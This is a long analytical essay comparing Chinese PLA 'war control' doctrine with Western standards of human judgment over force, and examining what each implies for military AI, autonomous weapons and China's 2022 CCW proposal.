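# Human control over force in Chinese and Western military doctrine, and what each implies for AI

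## What controlling force means, from the whole war to the single shot

Human control over military force is the ability of people in authority to decide whether armed forces use violence, against whom, within what limits and for how long. Governments adopting military artificial intelligence generally promise to keep that ability, but they mean different things by it. In the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, the established idea is war control, which means limiting a war's aims, scope, means, intensity and duration so that it serves political goals. The United States requires that its weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Many other states, along with campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, prefer meaningful human control, under which a person must have real understanding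 of and influence over each use of force, and be responsible for it.

People can control force at the level of the war (its aims, its scope, how it ends), the operation (the rules of engagement, the areas, the weapons allowed) or the single attack (this target, now). War control works mainly at the level of the war, and the Western standards work mainly at the level of the single attack. Strict control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another. A government could hold a war to narrow aims while machines selected the targets, or have a conscientious officer decide every shot in a war its leaders didn't know how to end. A fair judgement of which side is stricter therefore has to compare what each does at all three levels.

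### Three levels and a chain of command

The political leadership makes decisions about the war. In China this is the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping, and in the United States it is the president. Commanders below them turn the war's aims into operations and issue rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. At the lowest level, someone decides whether to fire.

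The chain of command is the line of authority that joins these people. Orders go down it and reports come back up. The American chain runs from the president through the secretary of defence to the combatant commanders, most of whom are responsible for a region of the world, and down to the unit. At each link a senior officer delegates part of his authority, within limits, and stays answerable for how his subordinates use it. How much they may decide alone varies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* tells airmen to expect an enemy who can cut their communications, and to be ready to carry on without them according to the commander's intent.

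In the same publication, American targeting takes place at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, and a target matters only so far as it supports an enemy activity that the commander needs to affect. The reason for a shot therefore comes from a higher level, and its consequences can reach that level too. A Pentagon manual publicized in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) contains a warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions". American procedure also requires separate review at a higher level for "sensitive targets", where the likely harm to civilians passes a threshold set at national level or the political fallout could be serious. So the United States controls force above the level of the single attack, though not under the name of human judgment over weapons.

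### Escalation

Escalation makes the levels hard to separate. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More bombing of the same kind may not count, but a single raid on a city that both sides had spared probably does.

Escalation can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. Iraq escalated deliberately in 1991 when it fired ballistic missiles at Israel to improve its position against the American-led coalition. Escalation is accidental when, for example, a crew bombs the wrong building or strays over a border. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act leads to a wider war that the actor did not foresee. Germany intended its unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War to break the stalemate without provoking a matching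 response, but the campaign brought the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected. Analysts at the Dutch research institute HCSS also distinguish vertical escalation, an increase in intensity, from horizontal escalation, a spread into new places, times or domains.

In one of RAND's cases, the American submarine war on Japanese shipping grew from near insignificance until it had destroyed Japan's economy, though no single action changed the terms of the conflict. Under a standard that governs attacks one at a time, a person can therefore approve every attack without anyone having decided on the campaign as a whole.

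How much this should worry anyone is open to dispute. A commentary from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, with few historical examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. If so, leaders' decisions deserve more attention than the mistakes of crews or machines. But that argument is about how wars start, while RAND is largely concerned with how they grow. Its list of American wars that took forms their planners had not anticipated includes Korea, Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Leaders may control the decision to fight and still lose control of the scale of the fighting. PLA writers seem to have moved towards this concern. In a 2016 study of more than two dozen PLA writings, the American research organisation CNA found a growing awareness in parts of the PLA that accidental or inadvertent escalation can lead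 to conflict.

### From detection to strike

For a single attack, American planners distinguish deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target turns up too late for that. Either kind of target may be moving or stationary. Dynamic targeting has six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects something of possible interest. Analysts identify it and pinpoint its location, and somebody keeps it in view. The commander and staff then choose a weapon, check the restrictions that apply and decide whether to approve the strike. A crew or a machine carries out the strike, and somebody checks the result.

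Having a human at every step does not ensure a good outcome. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts told him the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software able to compare the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision, at least in close combat on the ground. His story supports using such software better than it supports leaving the decision to a human, since his own judgment failed. He did, however, tell his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. People want that responsibility from human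 control as well as accuracy, and a system can provide one without the other.

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. China is a party to the protocol, and the United States accepts the basic duties as binding although it is not a party.

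Proportionality is the duty that connects a single attack to the levels above it, because nobody can weigh the military advantage of destroying a bridge without knowing how the bridge matters to the operation. Only commanders several levels up may know that. All three duties apply whatever the war is about. Forces can break them in a war that leaders keep short, limited and useful to their policy, or observe them scrupulously in one that is out of political control.

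### Where AI comes in

Most of the public argument has been about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are older than the present boom in AI. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, which could already detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and hit targets without an operator.

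AI is used much more widely as decision support, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall a demonstration in which an army corps using Maven needed 20 people to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Every American combatant command was using the system by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

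At higher levels, AI can advise on operations and on the war itself. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, begun in March 2025, brings AI into military planning, and a commander might also ask a model how an opponent would react to a blockade. American legislators have begun to address these uses separately. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 Senate defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. The existing American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover stand-alone planning software or AI advisers on strategy.

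People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. If a person is in the loop, the weapon cannot engage until that person approves. If a person is on the loop, they can only watch the weapon and stop it. If people are out of the loop, they have no part in the engagement. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous ones. The match is rough because the Pentagon defined its categories separately. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, points out that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

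Whether a weapon has a person in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop depends on how it is used as well as how it was built. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. Some analysts concluded from a UN report on the Libyan civil war that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces with no data link to anyone. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's strikes. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) prefer to apply the word "autonomous" to particular functions rather than whole systems. That seems right, because a drone may navigate with nobody in the loop and still need a person's approval to fire.

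Whether a person is in the loop is a poor guide to the quality of control, though. An operator who approves a target after an hour's study and one who approves it in two seconds are both in the loop. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Under an American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 but never published, AI would reportedly start some steps of the targeting process itself, under a human supervisor, whereas earlier rules had an operator start each one.

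### What the documents can prove

That last item comes from Amoussou (2026). *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* retells in French what Bloomberg reported about documents it had seen. It is decent evidence that the doctrine changed, but no evidence of its exact wording. Comparisons of Chinese and Western doctrine rest on papers of very unequal standing, and treating them as equals leads to many bad arguments.

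Directive 3000.09 binds the whole Department of Defense, from the Joint Staff to the combatant commands, so it is strong evidence of what American defense officials must do. But Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it allows waivers and doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The directive also doesn't prove that officials comply with it. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also knew of no Pentagon statement that it hadn't. The directive may also be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and no new version appears to have become public by early December.

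Published doctrine, such as the Air Force's targeting manual, is officially approved and gives officers a common way of thinking about a problem. It is good evidence of how a military intends to fight, but weaker evidence of what it did on a given day.

The best-known Chinese source, the *Science of Military Strategy*, is a teaching text that the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its National Defence University have each issued in several editions. It shows what the PLA teaches its officers and which ideas its institutions endorse, but it is not policy and officers do not have to follow it. At least some of the PLA's actual planning guidance is secret. RAND's glossary, for example, translates *gangyao*, a term in Chinese military writing, as a classified planning document. The presence or absence of a rule in the textbook therefore cannot prove whether a missile brigade's orders contain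 it. CNA also found that PLA authors seldom write "escalation control". They write "war control", "crisis management" or "war termination", so a reader who searches for the Western term may mistakenly conclude that they have neglected the subject.

Governments also submit papers and statements to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. These documents are the best evidence of what a government wants other governments to believe and accept. A government may be sincerely describing its practice or trying to restrict a rival, and readers can seldom tell which from the text alone.

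Newspapers vary most of all as evidence. An article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official paper, shows what an officer may say in public, because its editors approved it, but it commits no commander to anything. Independent reporters with good sources can reveal conduct that no official text would, but they can also repeat what one side assumes about the other. For example, a photo caption in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, an article on American commanders' views, stated that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans with AI. The caption is some evidence of how Americans who write about the military see China, but only the PLA's orders or a record of its conduct would show what it does.

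## China's doctrine of war control

The fullest public account of war control is in the *Science of Military Strategy*, and it differs between editions. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defence University, which teaches senior officers, wrote the 2020 edition. A change between 2013 and 2020 could therefore equally reflect a difference between the two institutions or a shift in PLA thinking.

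The 2001 edition has a whole chapter on war control. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett, 2016) reports that the chapter covers arms control, crisis control and the control of armed conflict, so war control on this view begins long before anyone fires. The PLA's official encyclopedia of 2007 defines it as the actions that "the people who guide strategy" take to monitor and limit a war's outbreak, development, scale, intensity and consequences. This definition assigns control to the leadership and gives no part in it to the soldier who fires or the operator who watches a screen.

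In 2013 the Academy made war control part of a broader concept, effective control, which has three parts. Establishing a posture means using armed strength in peacetime, together with politics, diplomacy, economic policy and culture, to put China in a favourable position. Preventing and controlling crises means stopping dangerous disputes from arising or from turning into war. Controlling the war situation means keeping a war within limits once it has begun and ending it on favourable terms.

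The 2020 edition drops the term "effective control" but keeps much of the substance, and it has chapters on crises and on war control. The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), the crisis chapter, still calls for China to cultivate good relations with major powers, make its surroundings secure and position its forces in advance. These measures amount to establishing a posture, though the chapter does not call them that.

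### What the leaders are to control

PLA writers list much the same things to control in a crisis as in a war: aims, area, means, intensity, tempo, cost and ending. Aims come first, because military goals exist to serve political ones. *War Control* (Laird, 2017) quotes the 2013 text's warning against a "blind expansion" of political goals when operations are going well, and against recklessness when the military goals are out of reach. The 2013 text advises commanders to push an enemy towards a settlement without threatening his survival or stripping him of all his forces. Fighting should stay inside a defined area. Commanders should rank targets by importance and should not concentrate on civilian ones.

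That last limit is listed as a way to keep a war small, not as a legal duty. The 2020 crisis chapter treats law mainly as an instrument. It advises China to act lawfully and to look for legal arguments that support its position and restrain its opponents, but it puts national interests first where they conflict with international law. This advice concerns the legal basis for acting in a crisis, not the rules on distinction and proportionality. Still, nobody could rely on war control to replace those rules.

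Lieutenant General Wang Xixin, then deputy commander of the Shenyang Military Region, wrote in 2014 that controlling war means protecting national interests with the least possible loss. He counted restoring stability after the fighting as part of war control.

The 2020 text gives more attention to ending a crisis than a Western reader might expect. It says leaders should stay alert until they are sure the calm is real, wind down at a pace that fits the other side's intentions, bargain over the terms, make sure goodwill gestures aren't misread, and end the crisis when it best suits China. Kaufman and Hartnett found that PLA writers prefer wars to end quickly and favourably, but accept that a country that cannot win may have to compromise to limit its losses.

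Kaufman and Hartnett read the doctrine as meant to keep a conflict from becoming too fast or too intense for China to shape its outcome. This does not commit the PLA to de-escalation. A leadership that deliberately intensified a war and could still steer it would be practising war control. The leadership can also change the limits, which bind commanders and any machines they use. Writers at the PLA National Defense University say that in a crisis, leaders may raise their objectives when things go smoothly, should lower them when progress stalls, and should abandon or change them when they become impossible.

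### Why the PLA wants wars controlled

The argument for war control starts from the idea that force is a tool of politics. In the words of the 2020 text, the military "cannot sing a one-man show" in a crisis, and it has to serve political needs throughout. An army that wins battles its government didn't need, or loses more in winning them than its government can bear, has failed even if it fought well.

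The destructiveness of modern weapons makes war control more urgent. According to the 2013 text, nuclear weapons brought the means of war into conflict with its ends, because no political goal was worth unlimited destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had to restrict their goals and fight limited wars under the nuclear threat. Modern conventional war is also ruinously expensive. Precise weapons make restraint more practical, since destroying a factory no longer requires flattening the district around it.

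This argument is strong because war control, unlike rules about single attacks, makes someone responsible for asking whether a campaign such as the American submarine war on Japan has gone beyond its purpose.

PLA writers also give an economic reason for controlling war. In 2004 Hu Jintao, then China's president, instructed the armed forces to protect a "period of strategic opportunity" in which the country could develop in peace. Laird found that the 2013 text explicitly tied limited war to the danger of nuclear war in only one section, and elsewhere mostly argued that an uncontrolled war would disrupt development. He concludes that the underlying fear is for the Communist Party, whose legitimacy depends on growth.

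If he is right, the motive for restraint could weaken. Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, had defined the period of opportunity as the first two decades of the century, which have now passed. The 2020 text still warns that a mishandled crisis could destroy the achievements of reform, so the economic argument has outlasted that period. But the argument depends on restraint being to China's advantage. If leaders came to believe that a larger war would serve China better, it would restrain them less than a fear of national destruction would.

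### Containing a crisis while profiting from it

Two features of the doctrine matter most for military AI. The first is that officers must both keep a conflict from growing and seize the initiative, exploiting any openings the conflict offers.

In a single 2010 article, three officers at the Shijiazhuang Army Command Academy discussed both restraint and early attack. Kaufman and Hartnett quote them as saying that restraining crises normally comes first, and that even in war the army should try to contain escalation. Laird quotes them on how to open a war, for which they described two opportunities to strike early. The PLA could hit an enemy that was still assembling its forces, or it could cross the border in strength once the signs of an invasion were clear.

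The officers add that such attacks must stay within the requirements of active defence. Under this long-standing strategic principle, China does not attack unless attacked, but may then fight offensively. Both of the blows they describe could come before the enemy has fired, so they fit active defence only if China can count itself as attacked based on a judgement about what the enemy will do next. In practice that judgement would rest on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and troop counts, which governments increasingly use AI to interpret.

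The 2020 text takes the same double approach to crises. It calls on leaders to respond as quickly as possible, decide without hesitation and rapidly display or adjust military power, but also to turn danger into opportunity and, where circumstances allow, enlarge their objectives. The 2013 text had recommended using a crisis to push through measures that would be hard to adopt in peacetime.

PLA writers arrange conflict on a scale that runs from crisis through military crisis, armed conflict and local war to total war. Some of them call the middle of this scale "quasi-war". Forces in a quasi-war are supposed to create the conditions for a political settlement while getting ready to win if the settlement fails, and these two tasks conflict. Suppose that the PLA moves missiles forward as a precaution. Its opponent cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so it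 disperses its aircraft and raises its alert level. Although neither side regards its own actions as aggressive, Chinese analysts now see the signs of an imminent attack that, on the three officers' argument, would justify striking first.

Fighting may even begin as a warning. The 2020 text says that where deterrence fails, a moderate amount of combat can deter the enemy further, so that a small battle prevents a large one. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, does not match the English exactly. *Understanding Weishe* (2025), an American study of the concept, argues that US forces need to understand the intent and messages behind such activity if they are to manage escalation. That is sensible advice, but an opponent under missile fire has very little time to work out whether the attack is a warning or the start of an invasion. Kaufman and Hartnett found nothing in PLA writing that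 would help an outside observer tell the difference.

PLA writers put some limits on seizing the initiative. Kaufman and Hartnett found that these writers also value stability and flexibility, and advise against entering a war before the country is ready to win it. But this advice assumes that China can choose when to fight, and the texts give little guidance for a commander surprised by the start of a war.

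A staff officer given both tasks can ask his superiors which matters more at the time. Planning software needs a weighting of the two before it can rank options, and the published doctrine doesn't provide one. If its designers scored plans mainly by how early they won the initiative, the software would recommend early attacks, and its users could defend each recommendation by quoting PLA textbooks.

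### Crises as something to calculate

The other feature is a belief that crises and wars can be forecast, calculated and managed. *Planning for Escalation*, Kaufman's chapter in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Modernizing Deterrence* (2023), describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. A commander with this aversion may accept a danger that his staff have studied and quantified but avoid a lesser one whose odds are unknown, so a convincing forecast could make him bolder.

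In 2014, Lieutenant General Liu Shenyang traced war control to control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system in a desired state by measuring it and correcting its errors. Other PLA officers think such control is now possible in war because better sensors make the battlefield easier to see, digital command systems shorten the time between a decision and its execution, and precise or non-lethal weapons let commanders adjust how much they destroy. Laird describes these officers as treating war control as an engineering problem.

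In the 2020 crisis chapter, the method begins with long-term forecasting from a large store of information. Early warning follows, with continuous monitoring and both qualitative and quantitative analysis. Staffs then write several contingency plans based on the worst case, so that leaders can choose one quickly when a crisis comes. Finally, everyone rehearses using computer simulations, war games and role play.

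A mistranslation in the published English version makes the warning stage seem less ambitious than it is. In the English, analysts "eliminate" weak or isolated signals of risk. In the Chinese, they promptly identify those signals, so as to turn the unexpected into the expected. A warning system built to do this would look for faint signals, and making it more sensitive would produce more false alarms. The chapter also tells leaders to take particular care not to mistake isolated incidents for deliberate plots, but it doesn't explain how a staff trained to catch every isolated signal can avoid reading too much into one.

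AI fits well with the doctrine of war control, and the PLA strategy textbook that teaches students to forecast crises and control wars now also teaches them about AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* reports that the 2020 edition has more material than the 2017 edition on "intelligentization", the PLA's term for bringing AI, robotics, autonomous systems and big data onto the battlefield. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the new edition makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The passage that the Jamestown Foundation quotes makes a weaker claim, that intelligentized features are becoming steadily more apparent in "informationized local wars", meaning limited wars fought with networked sensors, command systems and precision weapons.

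Kaufman found that PLA writers want systematic and quantitative methods partly to eliminate human error. Western arguments about military AI usually treat the human as a safeguard against the machine. An officer educated in the PLA's literature could reasonably take the opposite view, that software protects the leadership's intentions from the mistakes of tired or excitable subordinates. His concern would be control over the war, and there he would have a point, because local commanders sometimes get their governments into trouble.

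The PLA's 2020 authors admit that a real crisis may look very different from the planned one, and they repeat Dwight Eisenhower's saying, which they credit to Richard Nixon, that plans are useless but planning is essential. They call handling crises an art of compromise. But they also hold that politics ultimately determines whether a crisis can be controlled, and they make the strong claim that the parties can always find a balance of interests by bargaining.

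The most worrying question Kaufman raises is what PLA leaders would do in a situation they had never put through their elaborate evaluation process. AI might not help them, because a model trained on past and simulated crises is least reliable when events resemble neither, and its users may not notice that events differ from its training data.

### Where the doctrine is thin

American specialists have been asking since the mid-2000s whether the PLA has thought hard enough about losing control. Lonnie Henley, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's intelligence officer for East Asia, concluded in 2006 that Chinese military writers' work on the subject was at an early stage. RAND (2008) judged it "undertheorized and still under development". Both expected more work to follow, and it did, but Laird reviewed the newer writing in 2017 and thought its substance had hardly changed. He found no sustained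 discussion of accidental or inadvertent escalation, and no examples of actions that PLA commanders should avoid because they might worsen a crisis.

Kaufman and Hartnett had reached a milder verdict the year before, and they are probably the better guide on this point. Laird is a defence strategist who says he does not read Chinese, and he concentrated on selected themes, whereas Kaufman and Hartnett covered more of the literature. They reproduce lists from a National Defence University teaching text of actions that can trigger a crisis and responses that can escalate one. They also found some general discussion of how an opponent might see a deliberate act as escalatory when it wasn't meant that way.

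They found no link between that general discussion and the PLA's own habits. PLA writers recognise that accidents and misunderstandings can start wars, and they recommend attacking early, showing force and exploiting crises, but they don't ask whether these actions could cause the misunderstandings. Seven years later, Kaufman still found that they rarely acknowledged that an opponent might interpret the PLA's calming measures differently. This is the most serious criticism, and it still applies although the literature has grown.

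The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says that a future war may begin in space or cyberspace. It would allow limited operations in space as a warning or punishment, to stop an adversary from escalating there. According to Kaufman and Hartnett, some PLA writers consider such attacks less escalatory than ordinary combat. An opponent who depends on satellites to command forces or warn of a nuclear attack could easily consider them more escalatory.

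The 2020 crisis chapter goes only a little beyond the silence that Laird complained of. It treats accidental crises as a separate type, which neither side intends and which sudden or unforeseeable events set off. It describes the risk of such a crisis getting out of control as generally rather small, and as greater in crises created on purpose. Yet a few pages later it says that when states have a fundamental conflict of interest, an unexpected event is very likely to raise hostility because of old grievances. China has long-running disputes with the United States over Taiwan and with several neighbours over territory. The second passage is surely the relevant one for those relationships, and it undercuts the reassurance in the first.

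The collision of a Chinese naval fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island on 1 April 2001 gives some idea of how the doctrine compares with practice. The 2020 text would call this an accidental crisis. It advises leaders in such a crisis to keep several channels open, and says that communication matters more as the danger grows. The two presidents already had a direct hotline, but according to Laird, the Chinese side refused to use it. After a separate defence hotline was set up in 2008, China twice closed its end in response to American arms sales to Taiwan.

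Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist whose 2016 study Laird draws on, suggests that Chinese leaders may not regard silence in a crisis as a lapse. He thinks they might feel justified in refusing contact if an adversary used force first over territory that China controls. They might also refuse contact if an outsider intervened in a territorial dispute, to show that the outsider has no business there. An American intervention over Taiwan or in the South China Sea could meet one or both conditions. China might therefore use silence as a deliberate signal in the crises where communication would be most valuable.

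The Hainan case is limited evidence. It happened in the year the first war control chapter came out, long before the 2020 edition, and the dispute ended without fighting, as the later authors would expect of an accident. China also signed an agreement with the United States in September 2015 on using a military hotline and on encounters at sea and in the air. Timothy Heath, an American specialist on the PLA, took this as a sign that Beijing was anxious about militarised crises. Still, Hainan shows that leaders may not follow a sound textbook principle. Kaufman and Hartnett say they don't know how far the PLA has turned these ideas into operational doctrine.

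### Western escalation management

PLA writers openly based their theory of war control partly on Western theory. In 2005 a research department at the Academy of Military Science advised China to absorb the "reasonable points" of Western scholarship and use them to build a theory with Chinese characteristics. The 2020 text gives the PLA's definition of a military crisis alongside one by the political scientists Michael Brecher, a Canadian, and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, an American. Chinese and Western theorists both want to keep the aims, scope and intensity of a war in proportion to its political purpose.

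Chinese and Western writers differ over how much control is possible. Laird notes that Western writers tend to prefer "escalation management" to "escalation control", because the opponent has a will of his own and may misread any signal. Cold War theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn disagreed about much else but shared this assumption, which goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz.

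The PLA also emphasizes responding at the first possible moment, whereas American and Soviet strategists came to think after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that leaders should slow down military movements and create pauses for the two sides to assess proposals and talk. The political scientist Alexander George added that as a crisis intensifies, large numbers of standing orders come into effect within each government, and leaders may not know what all of them are. Ships, aircraft and missile units can then act in ways that contradict the message the leaders are trying to send. Automated systems would add to the number of such orders, and might carry them out faster than anyone could find and cancel them.

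Schelling was an economist, whereas the *Science of Military Strategy* is a book by officers for officers, so comparing them doesn't show that the West is cautious and China reckless. American officers' own doctrine looks much more like the PLA's. US joint planning has had a phase called "seize the initiative", and American enthusiasts for networked warfare promised to lift the fog of war in terms very close to those of PLA authors. Laird also notes this similarity, and finds the tension between speed and restraint unresolved in both militaries. The main difference is that American strategists also inherited a Cold War literature on why speed is dangerous, though their planners may not read it.

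*Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) shows this in practice, in a study of American policy after Russia's full-scale invasion. President Biden wanted to help Ukraine defend itself and to avoid a war between NATO and Russia. Those goals often conflicted, much as the PLA's two tasks do. The study describes the American response as learning by doing under radical uncertainty, with policy developing over time to reduce that uncertainty. A PLA planner might be alarmed by how improvised this was, but the approach has the advantage of assuming from the start that nobody knows exactly where the other side's limits lie.

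The Western literature is no further ahead on ending wars. In *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries*, Potter, Buchanan and Wesson (2026) set out the questions for a February 2026 workshop at Livermore, California. They asked which choices by the United States and its allies would discourage a nuclear-armed enemy from escalating further, encourage it to de-escalate, end the war and bring about a lasting peace. PLA writers have at least given their officers written guidance on ending a war and securing the peace, though no one has tested it in a war against a nuclear power.

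## What China says about human control of military AI

China set out its position on autonomous weapons most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a proposal to the government experts who discuss such weapons under the CCW. The paper hardly mentions the conduct of wars. China asks states to distinguish unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and to prohibit the first and regulate the second.

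### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

For China, an unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics. It is lethal, carrying enough explosive or other means to kill. It is autonomous, with no human intervention or control during "the entire process of executing a task". Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions, scenario or target. It evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. In paragraph 12 China suggests that states work towards a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, following the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers.

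China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". According to paragraph 13, this means people must be able to use the weapons in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Neither definition requires anyone to approve an attack. China's standard could therefore allow a person to be "on the loop", watching a weapon that chooses its own targets and ready to stop it. China also says the purpose of autonomy is to help weapons accomplish "battlefield missions assigned by human beings". On this view, people set the task and can call it off, and the machine may do much of the work in between. The paper does not specify whether the person in control should be an operator, a commander or someone higher up.

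The two classes leave a wide gap between them. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics doesn't cover a weapon with only four, so an arms maker could avoid the ban by adding a stop switch to a forbidden weapon or freezing its software so that it no longer learned. But the altered weapon would not automatically become acceptable, because an acceptable weapon must meet all the conditions for that class.

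Suppose an army builds a lethal drone to hunt enemy radars. It circles over an area that a commander has chosen and, without human intervention, attacks only signals that match a stored list of military radars. It has no radio link, which helps it resist jamming but means nobody can call it off. The ban doesn't cover this drone because it has only three of the five characteristics: it discriminates between targets, and its software never changes. But it isn't acceptable either, since nobody can suspend it. The Israeli Harpy is a similar weapon. A drone that attacked every vehicle it met but had a working stop switch would also be neither banned nor acceptable, because the switch would exempt it from the ban but its attacks would still be indiscriminate.

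How strict China's position is depends on how it treats the weapons in this gap. If paragraph 13 sets requirements for every weapon outside the ban, the army would have to redesign its radar-hunting drone or give it up, and China's position would be stricter than most of its critics suppose. If paragraph 13 only describes acceptable weapons, the army could keep the drone. Paragraph 14 suggests the weaker reading, because China says there that countries should decide on their own measures in light of their national situation, which would let a state regulate the drone by writing a manual for it.

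China also leaves the list of characteristics open-ended, saying that it should include, but not be limited to, the five. Paragraph 12 does not say that *only* weapons with all five deserve a ban. If the list is cumulative, as it appears to be, each new characteristic would be another condition for a weapon to meet, so the ban would cover fewer weapons. A generous reader could instead take the wording as an invitation to add grounds for prohibition.

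The proposal would ban a weapon only if it kills indiscriminately, and this condition limits the proposal more than any other. The duty of distinction already forbids forces to use a weapon that kills regardless of its target. A treaty that banned such weapons only if they were also unsupervised, unstoppable and self-improving would forbid hardly any attack that the law of war now allows. It could still add something if it stopped states from building or owning them, but the paper calls only for more "self-restraint" in research and development.

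### The critics and China's reply

China had used almost the same five characteristics in April 2018. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that they would exclude any weapon with even limited human involvement and some ability to tell legitimate targets from others, as well as any weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down if it malfunctioned. She argued that a ban on the weapons that still met the definition might be symbolic, while implicitly legitimising all the others.

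Kania had other reasons for suspicion. On 13 April 2018 China's delegation called for a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons and, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, stressed that the ban should cover only their use. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania also found that the PLA itself used a much broader definition. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms describes an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, without requiring that the weapon be unstoppable or evolve.

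The 2022 paper partly answers her objection. In 2018, China used the five characteristics to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked one of them fell outside the discussion. The 2022 paper uses them to define only the unacceptable class. A weapon with a shutdown switch therefore still counts as an autonomous weapon, and China agrees that states should regulate it. The effect of this concession depends on the regulations, which China leaves to each state.

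Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, renewed the criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He found that China kept the cumulative threshold unchanged in its contributions to the expert group through 2025, and argued that it leaves out many of the systems China is developing. Some of these could fail to tell civilians from fighters in cluttered surroundings. Mako adds that it is harder to say who should answer for an unlawful attack when a machine makes much of the choice with little human involvement. That is a serious problem, though not unique to China's proposal. He is less fair when he says the proposal requires only "appropriate" human involvement for weapons outside the ban. The word does not appear in the 2022 paper, and paragraph 13 calls for more.

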